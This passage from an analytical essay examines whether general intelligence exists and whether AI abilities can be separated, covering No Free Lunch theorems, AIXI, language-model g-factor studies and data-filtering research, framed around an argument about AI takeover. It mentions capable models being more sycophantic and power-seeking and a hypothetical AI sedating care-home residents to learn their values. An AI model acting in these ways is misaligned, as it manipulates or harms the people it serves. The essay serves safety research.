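Critics have argued that universal intelligence is impossible because of the no free lunch theorems, which one of Shapira's commenters also used against goal-completeness. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider a finite set *X* of places to look and a finite set *Y* of values that might be there. A problem is a function *f* that assigns a value in *Y* to each place in *X*. A search algorithm looks at one place at a time, never looks at the same place twice, and can use the values it has found to decide where to look next. For any two search algorithms *a* and *b*, any number of looks *m* and any sequence of values *d*,

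Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*),

where both sums run over all possible functions *f*. P is the probability that the algorithm finds exactly the values *d*, in that order, in its first *m* looks. It follows that any measure of success that depends only on the values found has the same average for both algorithms. For example, an algorithm that climbs hills is no better at finding the highest point, averaged over all functions, than one that descends them. The theorem ignores how long an algorithm takes to decide where to look.

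The smallest interesting example is the three boxes from the discussion of goal-completeness, where each of the eight arrangements of prizes is one function. Opening box A and then box B fails to find a prize only if both are empty, which is true of two functions, one with a prize in C and one without. The search therefore succeeds in the other six. Opening any other pair of boxes also succeeds in six of the eight.

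Choosing the second box after seeing what is in the first doesn't help. The first box has a prize in four functions. In the other four, whichever box is opened second has a prize in two, so the two boxes again contain a prize in six functions.

Legg and Hutter reply that these theorems don't apply to their measure, because it doesn't weight all environments equally. The real world isn't a uniform draw from all functions either. If one café charges £4 for a coffee, the café next door probably charges about the same, whereas in a typical function its price could be anything. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that, for functions of real numbers, the theorems hold only in a few extreme cases with little practical importance. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* identifies the other distributions over problems that would give the same result, and concludes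 that we can't expect the necessary conditions to hold. In the boxes example, the search order makes no difference only if shuffling the boxes leaves the probability of every arrangement unchanged.

As with goal-completeness, this reply concedes that a generalist does well only because its assumptions suit our world. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, expresses this with a formula that we can write in simplified form as

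expected performance of *a* = Σ P(*f*) · (performance of *a* on *f*).

P(*f*) is the probability of meeting problem *f*, and it doesn't depend on the algorithm. An algorithm does well if it performs best on the problems that are most likely to come up. Wolpert points out that knowing P(*f*) isn't uniform isn't enough to choose an algorithm. If you learn that some arrangements of prizes are more likely than others, you still don't know whether to open box A or box C first, because every distribution that makes A the better first choice has a mirror image that makes C better.

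The weights 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> are therefore an assumption about which environments matter. Hutter later co-wrote a paper that used a similar preference for short programs to argue against the no free lunch theorems, and Wolpert makes this same criticism of it. In Wolpert's view, anyone who assumes a particular distribution can show that some algorithms are better than others, which is consistent with the theorems.

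Premise 2 can still be true despite this concession, because it only has to cover cognitive tasks in our world. But for it to be true, the assumptions that help an AI judge what people want must also help it write software and plan strategy. They might, since all three tasks involve the same world and many of the same facts, but the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula don't show that they do.

The no free lunch theorems don't refute it either. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) cites them in arguing that an AI that has to "fold proteins and fold laundry" probably won't match a specialist at folding proteins, unless it develops specialised parts of its own. It also cites *negative transfer*, in which learning one task makes a system worse at another. This may well happen, but the theorems give little support to the paper's conclusion, because an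 AI could be excellent at both proteins and laundry and still satisfy the theorems by doing badly on functions that nobody will ever encounter. The exception for specialised parts also matters, because an AI with one part that understood people and another that wrote software could still use both to take over.

### The choice of reference machine

The complexity of an environment depends on the programming language used to describe it. For example, chess would have a very short program in a language with a single symbol for its rules. Legg and Hutter therefore measure complexity on a fixed *reference machine*, which can be any Turing-complete machine of a suitable type. Any such machine can simulate any other using a translation program, so switching machines changes complexities by at most a fixed number of bits. But a change of 20 bits can multiply an environment's weight by about a million.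 Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine could change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how large the effect can be. It takes any rule of behaviour a computer can follow, such as "do nothing", and defines an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent obeys the rule but never rewards it again once it disobeys. Some reference machines have a very short program for this environment, and an AIXI that uses one of them starts out almost certain that it is in this environment.

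Suppose AIXI gives the trap a probability of about 99%, and expects to collect 0.3 of the maximum reward by doing nothing. If it disobeys, it can expect at most about 0.01 of the maximum, because it has only about a 1% chance of not being in the trap. It therefore does nothing, and never finds out that it was wrong, because the trap looks exactly like a normal environment to an agent that obeys the rule.

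An AIXI built with one reference machine can therefore score as close as we like to the minimum on another. Conversely, any rule that a computer can follow, including "do nothing", gets nearly the highest possible score on some reference machine. It is also easy to rig the measure against any agent whose first action we can predict. We choose a reference machine that gives nearly all the weight to an environment where that action leads to no reward ever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward.

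Such machines seem contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that we should consider them unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. We could require the reference machine to be able to imitate some accepted machine with a short translation program, but then we would have to choose the accepted machine. The rule might not exclude much either, because with the 99% trap, the bad machine needs only 7 extra bits to run the good machine's programs. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

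The problem is worse for agents than for systems that only predict. Changing the reference machine adds only a limited number of errors for a system that predicts a sequence, because it sees the next symbol whether or not it guessed correctly, but an agent sees only the consequences of what it does. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats that bad initial assumptions can prevent AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, and that making it explore more can help, but exploration can be dangerous. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best possible in the long run whatever the reference machine. To achieve this, it has to try actions that it knows are very likely to have extremely bad results. For example, an AI that learned about human values this way might sedate the residents of a care home to find out whether they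 objected.

### What a high score would imply

According to Legg and Hutter, an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. Premise 2 requires more than this, because a takeover depends on particular abilities, and a high average doesn't guarantee any of them. In the toy case, the generalist scored higher under the original weights even though it was nearly useless in the care home.

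The formula also limits how much any one failure can matter. An agent that gets no reward in an environment with a complexity of *n* bits loses at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> from its score, which is less than 10<sup>−30</sup> for *n* = 100. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of ordinary text, far too little to describe a person. So an agent could completely misjudge what a widow with dementia would want, fail to persuade her son to sell the house, or fail to write the software for his bank, and still have almost the maximum score.

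A defender of premise 2 could reply that no realistic agent would have such odd gaps. A realistic agent would presumably do well in a huge range of environments by learning, and the same method of learning might also work on people and software. This is plausible as a claim about how real agents would get their scores, but the score itself doesn't imply it. Leike and Hutter note that an agent could get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by memorising what AIXI would do for a fixed number of steps and then repeating one action forever. Nobody could compile that list of actions in practice, but an agent that had it would score very highly without learning anything.

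A low score would not be evidence that an AI is harmless. Deep Blue scores badly despite its brilliant chess, and so would an AI that was brilliant only at weapons design and computer intrusion, because the complicated environments that call for such skills have hardly any weight in the score.

Even the maximum score doesn't guarantee a particular skill. Leike and Hutter cite a proof by Laurent Orseau that in some computable environments AIXI never learns to act optimally. To support premise 2, a measure would have to show how well an agent does at its worst relevant task, and the tasks would have to include judging what people want, persuading them and programming AI.

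## Whether humans show that a universal intelligence is possible

Humans judge what other people want, persuade them and program AI, all with the same kind of brain. People who believe in general intelligence often rely on this fact more than on any theorem. Neither Turing's universal machine nor Legg and Hutter's formula shows that these three abilities have to go together.

### One brain, many skills

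Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the two species share most of their DNA. Yet humans have learned to balance chemical equations and debug programs, and chimpanzees have not. Natural selection can't have favoured these skills directly, because they didn't help our ancestors have more children.

The obvious explanation is that tasks that look very different involve much of the same mental work. A nurse scheduling shifts at a care home and a programmer designing a payroll system both have to break the job into steps, imagine how each could go wrong, and change the plan when one does. If a few changes to an ape's brain made it better at this shared work, the ape would have become better at thousands of tasks at once, including some that didn't exist yet. A separate evolved ability for each task can't explain programming, because computers are less than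 a century old.

Some of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is cultural, since a person who grew up alone wouldn't discover chemistry either. But culture helps only a brain that can absorb it. Psychologists have raised chimpanzees in human homes and taught them for years, and none of the chimpanzees learned algebra.

In the comments on Stuart Armstrong's *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that building a general intelligence and letting it specialise seems to be one of the best ways to get a job done. If specialised minds were the best way to do each job, he reasoned, evolution should already have filled the world's niches with specialists. Instead, humans moved into hundreds or thousands of domains, such as chemical engineering, before evolution had produced specialists for them.

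The absence of a species that outperforms humans is stronger evidence about hunting than about programming. Evolution had millions of years to produce a better hunter than a human with a spear, but it couldn't select for programming until humans invented computers. We therefore can't conclude much about whether a species evolved to program would be better at it than we are.

Armstrong replied that most animal minds are extremely specialised, and that human societies took a very long time to become powerful because each generation had to build on the last. He concluded that "a minimum of understanding and planning go a long way". Dai thought this could explain why humans seem so unimpressive. Evolution raises intelligence slowly, so the first species to develop technology would have barely enough intelligence to do so, and much greater intelligence might be possible. Armstrong pointed out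 that this requires a further claim, that *more* understanding would continue to help.

Dai cited John von Neumann, who did important work in mathematics, physics, economics and computing, as evidence. Returns to general intelligence don't seem to diminish much up to von Neumann's level, and Dai thought it would be surprising if they started diminishing just above it. Armstrong answered that people like von Neumann show only that several specialised abilities are correlated in humans, and that AIs need not have the same correlation.

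### What generality might cost

Armstrong believed that general intelligence was possible and deserved the most worry, but he suspected that people on his side of the debate had overestimated how likely it was. He argued that humans are poor generalists by any measure that isn't centred on humans. For example, we would be hopeless at predicting what a randomly chosen, complicated Turing machine would do next. Dai objected that nothing with limited computing power can predict random Turing machines. This is a fair objection, because a test that everything fails can't show that humans are unusually narrow. Armstrong has better support from a prototype intelligence test on which humans did not clearly outperform standard learning programs, though its designers doubted that it measured intelligence properly.

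He also argued from history that AI researchers had hoped for general intelligence from the start but had built programs that could play chess or drive a car and do little else. This was a reasonable summary in 2014, but large language models have made it much less convincing.

His more lasting contribution is a small model of how generality could be possible and still be a bad bargain. He gives each mind a score from 0 to 100 for social, spatial and scientific ability. A mind's power is the product of the three scores, because Dai's argument suggests that a more balanced rival would defeat a mind that was very weak in one of them. Armstrong then supposes that the following three minds take equal effort to build:

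| Social, spatial and scientific ability | Sum of scores | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 1,000 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 45 | 2,000 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 110 | 2,500 |

Multiplying the scores favours balance. With 30 points to distribute, (10, 10, 10) has a power of 1,000 and (20, 5, 5) has only 500. The extreme specialist has the highest power in the table because the same effort gives it 110 points instead of 30. Its power is 25 times its social score, so it would overtake the balanced mind at any social score above 40. The result therefore depends on how much effort it takes to specialise. Armstrong suggests that high social ability might be fairly easy to build but delicate, so that improving the same brain's spatial ability would disrupt it. Alternatively, it might be easier for a system to improve itself within a narrow domain.

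A natural response is to build several specialists and join them. Armstrong assumes that this works badly, so that joining (100, 5, 5) to (5, 100, 5) gives only (21, 21, 5). The combined mind has a power of 2,205, less than the 2,500 of each specialist alone. Joining them perfectly would give (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000. This assumption affects the model more than any other, and Armstrong had little evidence for it beyond the trouble people have in working with computers, even though he himself usually pictured a dangerous AI as a network of specialists.

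One commenter pointed out that a known algorithm combines the predictions of several experts optimally. Armstrong answered that the hard part is combining experts on different subjects, such as a program that socialises and one that predicts the stock market. Another commenter gave the example of Columbus, who had to decide how much time to spend charming royalty, inspecting ships and testing his crew. Separate experts could have advised him on each, but somebody would still have had to weigh their advice and make a single plan, which takes some generality, though perhaps not much.

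Armstrong concluded that the most effective and dangerous AI might combine minimal general intelligence with an overwhelming advantage in one narrow ability. Dai largely agreed that such AIs might be easier to build than general ones, and described the (100, 5, 5) mind as brilliant at taking power over human societies but stupid about what to do with it. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make a harmless adviser by building a specialist in understanding people, because social ability in Armstrong's model covers both understanding people and getting them to do things. An adviser on human values might therefore look exactly like his most powerful mind.

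Sotala suggested in a comment that the nearest thing to a general intelligence might be a module that acquires skills by producing specialised modules for particular domains, though it wouldn't be generally intelligent by itself. He thought humans could acquire many skills with practice and instruction, as long as they could translate a new domain into one their brains already handle. This explains the range of human skills and the gaps in it. It also fits the weaker version of premise 2, that a general intelligence could learn any cognitive skill but might not have done so yet.

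### LeCun against Hassabis and Musk

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, denies that human intelligence is general. In a 2019 interview with Lex Fridman, excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, he imagined cutting a baby's optic nerve and inserting a device that scrambled its million or so fibres, always in the same way. He was certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because neurons in the visual cortex connect mainly to their neighbours and the device would send signals from neighbouring points in the world to widely separated parts of the brain.

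LeCun added a counting argument much like Yudkowsky's about the photographs of tanks. If each fibre is either on or off, a million fibres allow *N* = 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> combinations of signals and 2<sup>*N*</sup> rules for recognising a pattern in them, and the brain can compute only a tiny fraction of these rules. (In the interview LeCun gave the number of combinations instead of the number of rules, but the correct figure suits his argument even better.)

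Like Yudkowsky's count, this count applies to every learner, so it proves very little about humans. Almost all of the rules are also patternless lists of answers that nobody would want. The scrambled nerve is more interesting because the device destroys no information. A program could work out which fibres belong next to each other, since neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness. If the visual cortex couldn't do this, as LeCun believes, it relies on a built-in assumption about the world. But people born blind become programmers and lawyers, so a brain can have specialised hardware for vision and still have a very broad ability to learn.

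In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He gave chess as an example of a task humans are bad at, because we don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves. According to Fast Company's *Yann LeCun calls BS on "artificial general intelligence"* (2025), he also thinks humans are very good at social interaction. If he's right, understanding what other people want may be one of our specialities rather than a product of general intelligence, which would count against premise 1. An AI might then learn to do it with a specialised ability too.

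Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he argued that a general system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines. He also thought LeCun had missed what was impressive about chess, which is that humans, though imperfect players, invented it, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

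LeCun and Hassabis could both be right. With enough paper, a person could run an unscrambling program by hand on the million signals from the scrambled nerve and eventually work out that there was a cat in the room. That person would be general in the Turing-machine sense but still unable to see the cat. The invention of chess is stronger evidence for Hassabis's view, because humans did it in ordinary lifetimes with ordinary memories.

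*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which LeCun co-wrote in February 2026, answers Hassabis and Musk directly. It argues that even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, limited time, memory and attention let us handle only a small fraction of possible problems, and that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. It also accuses people who call humans general of circular reasoning, because they define generality by what humans can do and then present humans as the model of it. For example, we call Magnus Carlsen brilliant at chess because we compare him with other people, but it isn't especially hard to write a program that plays much better.

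Carlsen's defeats show that the best human performance can be quite poor, but not that the range of human abilities is narrow. A chimpanzee can't learn the rules of chess, and Carlsen could presumably learn to write a chess program. The paper says that humans adapt extremely well "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address", but we didn't evolve to do chemistry or programming. We could broaden the description to include any task that uses abilities we evolved for something else, but then it would include most of what matters to premise 2.

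The paper proposes a different goal for AI research, *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, which means an AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and at useful tasks they can't. It proposes measuring this by how quickly the AI learns new skills. LeCun and his colleagues refuse to call this general intelligence, but such an AI could learn to program, persuade and plan better than any human, so the change of name would do little to reassure somebody worried about takeover.

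### Human limits and the single scale

Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, had already argued that humans are not general intelligences. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, so humans aren't general if there is even one task that another agent can learn and we can't. His examples include estimating what a person's face looks like from their voice and telling from a picture of their retina whether they smoke, both of which narrow AI systems could already do. To show that a task is beyond humans, he suggests estimating how fast an average person learns it and checking whether even a 120-year lifetime would be too short.

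By this definition an AGI can learn everything that anything can learn, so it is already a superintelligence. Yampolskiy concludes that the debate about how quickly AI would advance from AGI to superintelligence "resolves to hard takeoff, from definitions", where "hard takeoff" means a very rapid advance. But how long the advance takes doesn't depend on how we define AGI. Machines that beat humans at nearly everything might exist for decades before one of them could learn everything, and under his definition they wouldn't be called AGI. Yampolskiy himself says that an AI can be dangerous without being general if it is better than humans in a few strategic domains.

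In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) object to ranking minds on a single scale. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are a huge number of both, and no correct way to weight them. One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, while an equally reasonable formula might give it a completely different score. The comparison between the generalist and the care-home adviser in the last section had the same problem, since changing the weights was enough to reverse their order.

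Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains, worse than humans in others and prone to mistakes that few people would make. They think such mistakes are weaker evidence against general intelligence than critics suppose. An image classifier may confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence. Likewise, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that an AI has the other abilities that usually accompany such a score in people.

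Hassabis described a similar pattern in New Delhi in February 2026, when he called current systems "jagged intelligences" because they could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but sometimes failed at elementary maths if someone phrased the question in a certain way. *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years*, in the Hindustan Times, presents this inconsistency as the biggest obstacle to AGI, which he defined as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel instead expect AI to keep an unfamiliar mixture of strengths and weaknesses as long as its architecture differs from ours.

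Chilson and Schwitzgebel's point about weights doesn't by itself show that a single scale of intelligence fails. If one mind is better than another at every task, it scores higher whatever weights we choose, so a single scale would work well if all abilities rose together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel acknowledge that such a scale loses more information the more weakly abilities are correlated. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argues that human intellectual skills correlate poorly, but Armstrong, who is also sceptical of a single general ability, accepts that they do correlate in humans. The human evidence therefore supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel less than they suggest, although AIs could well be different. Their warning against judging a system's other abilities from one test is better supported. An AI that judges plans for a care home as well as a nurse does could be far better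 or far worse than a nurse at programming.

### The sense of "general" that premise 2 needs

Premise 2 doesn't require universal intelligence. Taking over the world doesn't require seeing through a scrambled optic nerve or navigating by echolocation, so most of the limits that LeCun and Yampolskiy describe don't affect the premise. Hassabis's Turing-machine sense isn't enough, because it allows unlimited time. The premise needs a general ability to learn all the tasks in the argument to a high standard in a realistic amount of time. These tasks are judging what people want, persuading them, programming AI and planning strategy. To rule out a harmless adviser, it must also be true that an AI can't be good at judging what people want without this general ability.

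Humans show that one kind of mind can learn all these tasks. This is good evidence that a machine could too, and Carlsen's losses to computers suggest that human performance is not the upper limit. But humans don't show that the tasks are inseparable. We descend from apes that formed alliances and outwitted each other, so the ability to learn chemistry arose in an animal that was already good at handling its companions. That may be an accident of our history, and with only one such species to study, we can't tell. An AI with a different history might learn chemistry without learning to handle people, or the other way round.

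Also, no one person has the full range of skills that humans have as a species. A care-home nurse may know exactly why the residents would hate a plan without ever having written code. But whether she can program depends on what she has spent her time learning, and a language model trained on most of the internet learns from both nursing handbooks and programming manuals.

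## Whether abilities rise together in AI systems and whether they can be separated

Developers have now built hundreds of language models, so researchers can test premise 2. If general intelligence is one ability that covers every cognitive task, a model that beats another at one task should usually beat it at the rest. It should also be hard to remove one ability from a model without damaging the others.

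### How to extract a general factor

Suppose four models take three tests and get these scores out of 100:

| Model | Programming | Maths | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| D | 80 | 50 | 70 |

The correlation is 0.8 between programming and maths, 0.8 between maths and moral judgement, and 0.6 between programming and moral judgement. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no tendency to do so. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on very different mental tests are also positively correlated, and proposed that a single "general intelligence" was the cause.

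To summarise the table in one number per model, we first rescale the scores on each test to have the same average and spread, so that no test counts more just because its scores vary more. We then find the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most between models. Statisticians call this sum the *first principal component*, one version of a *general factor*. The weights are 0.56 for programming, 0.61 for maths and 0.56 for moral judgement.

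The share of all the variation that this one number captures is *λ*/*K*, where *K* is the number of tests and *λ* is the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations. If every pair of tests has the same correlation *r*, and *r* is positive, the share is

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*.

In the example, *λ* is 2.47, so the share is 82%. It would be 100% if all the correlations were 1, and 33% if they were all 0. Even with a share of 82%, model C has the highest general score but model D is better at programming.

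### What the tables show

In real models, a general factor usually explains a large share of the variance in test scores. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports a share of 66% for 591 models and 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models and 10 tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports 90% for 19 models and five tests, which covered general knowledge, school maths, competition maths, programming and graduate-level science. In people, the share is typically 40% to 60%.

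These figures don't show that language models have more unified minds than people. If we gave the same tests to five-year-olds and adults, we would also find a very large general factor, because the adults would do better at everything. Krakauer's models range from fairly weak ones released in 2023 to much stronger ones released after September 2024. When he compared each model only with the trend for its release date, the share fell from 90% to 77%, so most of the general factor isn't an effect of release dates. But models released in the same month also differ in size and training budget, and an increase in either can raise all the scores at once. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), size alone explained 25% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor.

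The number of factors also depends on the analysis. The same review describes earlier research that found three abilities instead of one, with a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac needed a second, weaker factor for knowledge, reading and writing. They preferred to call their general factor "achievement" instead of "intelligence", because the models looked more like people who had learned a lot than people who are good at solving new kinds of problems.

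Krakauer argues that the general factor is now weakening. On a set of four tests, it accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later ones, which include models that reason at length before they answer. The last figure is based on only four models, so it could easily be due to chance. The tests were also becoming too easy. When all the leading models score above 90%, more of the remaining differences are due to luck, and luck on one test doesn't carry over to another, so correlations fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before.

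He also subtracted the general factor from the five-test table. Seven of the ten correlations became negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialisation, but the subtraction itself produces most of the effect. Subtracting something close to the average of five scores leaves five remainders that add up to about zero, so their average correlation must be about −1/4 whatever the models are like. The individual correlations are more informative. Competition maths and graduate science were still positively correlated (0.59), as were school maths and programming (0.53), but school maths and graduate science had a strong negative correlation (−0.80). So there are real trade-offs, but only within the tenth of the variance that remains after removing the general factor.

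Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, summarises each model in a single number. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 tests, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a test:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *α* is a positive number that measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. For example, ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and an *α* of 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 25% on it, and one with a capability of 150 should score 72%. On WeirdML, which has the same difficulty but an *α* of 0.08, the same two models should score 39% and 59%.

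In this formula the model with the higher *C* has the higher expected score on every test, so the other model can outscore it only through noise. The index therefore assumes that abilities rise together, and is evidence that they do only to the extent that the formula fits the scores. The fit is fairly good. Epoch AI compared how pairs of tests rank the models they share and found a median correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 for tests of the same kind, such as two maths tests, and not much lower, at 0.68, for tests of different kinds, such as maths and programming. But according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a highly specialised model can get a low index despite being very good in its own field. An adviser that understood people and could do little else would therefore get a low index.

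In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component captures only about half of the variance in models' benchmark scores. Models score high on the second component, which is barely distinguishable from noise, if they are good at tasks such as operating a computer but weak at vision and very hard maths. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the lowest was OpenAI's GPT-5. The ranking of two companies' models can therefore reverse when the task changes from using software to proving theorems. Epoch AI thinks this pattern reflects what Anthropic chose to work on.

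Krakauer's 90% and Epoch AI's 50% differ so much partly because they come from different models and tests. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) warns that such factors depend strongly on both. Including people's scores would change the result further. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many language models have shown the opposite pattern, and no single number can account for both. Including other kinds of machines would change the result even more. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a self-driving car with a chessboard in full view of its camera couldn't make a legal move, and that the best chess program couldn't find its way to city hall. So the general factor describes language models that developers built in similar ways for similar customers, and is much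 less informative about the full range of machines that somebody could build.

### Moral knowledge and moral behaviour

None of these analyses was designed to test whether a model that is better at maths also understands people better. Ren, Basart and colleagues came closer in *Safetywashing* (2024). They suspected that many AI safety tests mostly measure general capability, which would let a company present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. They scored 26 chat models on general capability, using the first principal component of 12 capability tests, and checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their general ranking.

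One of the safety tests, ETHICS, measures whether a model can recognise right and wrong in everyday situations, which is roughly level 1 of understanding human values. Its correlation with the general score was 0.82, compared with 0.78 for a test of graduate-level science questions. The general score therefore predicted quite well how these models would do on ETHICS.

Tests of behaviour gave the opposite result. Ren and colleagues scored every test so that higher meant safer. On a test of whether models repeat a user's preferred answer, the correlation between score and capability was −0.67, so more capable models tended to do this more. On MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which a player can seek power and harm others, the correlation was −0.50, though the models' scores didn't differ much. More capable models knew more about right and wrong but didn't behave better, which fits the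 distinction between knowing what people value and caring about it.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the later *MoReBench* scores track general capability less closely. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest general models of 2025, was much worse at weighing considerations than a version of Qwen3. The ability to recognise familiar wrongs may rise with general capability more reliably than the judgement an adviser needs in unfamiliar cases.

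### Why abilities can rise together without needing each other

Hotels with good restaurants tend to have good swimming pools. Neither depends on the other, but expensive hotels can afford both and their guests expect both. Developers of language models similarly have large budgets and customers who want a model that can write software, summarise a contract and comfort a friend.

Epoch AI draws the same distinction with two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, and developers work on each one separately because customers demand it. Test scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI regards Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming agents didn't make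 its models exceptional at advanced maths. The large sums that developers spend on training material for particular industries may be better evidence, though a model might learn general lessons from that material too. If developers found it more profitable to build specialists, as *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* predicts, the correlations could fall even if the abilities depended on each other in the same way as before.

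Tests can also be correlated because they draw on some of the same small skills. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed this explanation in 1916 as an alternative to Spearman's, and Krakauer mentions it. Suppose a mind has 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws equally on 60 of them, chosen at random. Two tests will share 36 skills on average, so their correlation will be about 36/60, or 0.6. By the formula above, the general factor in a set of 12 such tests will account for about 63% of the variance. That is close to Ilić and Gignac's 66%, even though this mind has no general ability.

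If Thomson's theory holds for language models, whether a developer can separate two abilities depends on which small skills each one uses. If programming and moral judgement share 36 skills, and programming uses another 24 that moral judgement doesn't, a developer could remove those 24 and ruin the model's programming without affecting its moral judgement. Removing any of the shared 36 would harm both.

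A single system with good moral judgement that couldn't program well would refute the claim that the first ability requires the second, even if the correlation between them across all other systems were 0.99. Delphi is such a system for level 1, since it gave respectable verdicts on everyday situations but couldn't program. Nobody has shown a comparable system for level 2, but that might only be because nobody has tried to build one, since a company that can sell a model that does both has little reason to leave out the programming. To find out whether the abilities can be separated at that level, researchers have to change what one model learns, keep everything else as similar as possible, and see which abilities disappear.

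### Removing knowledge from a model

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this with biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from all the text. For another, they removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, such as "pathogen". This removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. For a third, they used a gentler filter in the final phase, in which a small classifier checked the documents the blocklist had caught and restored those it judged harmless.

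The researchers then tested the models on facts related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. Without a list of possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, though still worse than the unfiltered model. The researchers found no overall loss in everyday reasoning, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

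Developers can also try to remove knowledge after training. One method, *circuit breaking*, trains a finished model to scramble its processing of dangerous material while preserving its processing of everything else. At first this worked about as well as filtering. But further training on Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons quickly undid the effects of circuit breaking, but not those of filtering. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of training, on 300 million tokens, meant to teach them the missing material. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the text the models originally learned from, isn't very much.

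Dropping whole documents wastes a lot of harmless text. For example, a report of a football match might be dropped because of one sentence about treating a torn ligament. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to train models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to be capable in biology but not in medicine. A classifier marked the medical tokens. The researchers then stopped the model from learning to predict those tokens, and in one version of the method they also replaced them with a placeholder.

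Hiding the tokens worked best. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When the researchers dropped whole documents instead, the figure was about 1/30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the models with token filtering scored close to chance. When asked about health in ordinary language, one filtered model answered that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The models with token filtering did slightly worse than normal at biology and no worse at other sciences or the humanities.

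The filtering became more effective as the models got larger, and it was harder to undo than removing knowledge after training. Restoring the largest model's medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens when Rathi and Radford had hidden the medical tokens during training as when a standard unlearning method had removed the knowledge afterwards. The filtered models could still tell that a question was medical, and after the same refusal training, the model trained with hidden tokens refused such questions twice as often as an unfiltered model. An adviser without medical knowledge could therefore learn to refer medical questions to a doctor, but it might not know which kind, because filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease.

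### What removing facts shows about skills

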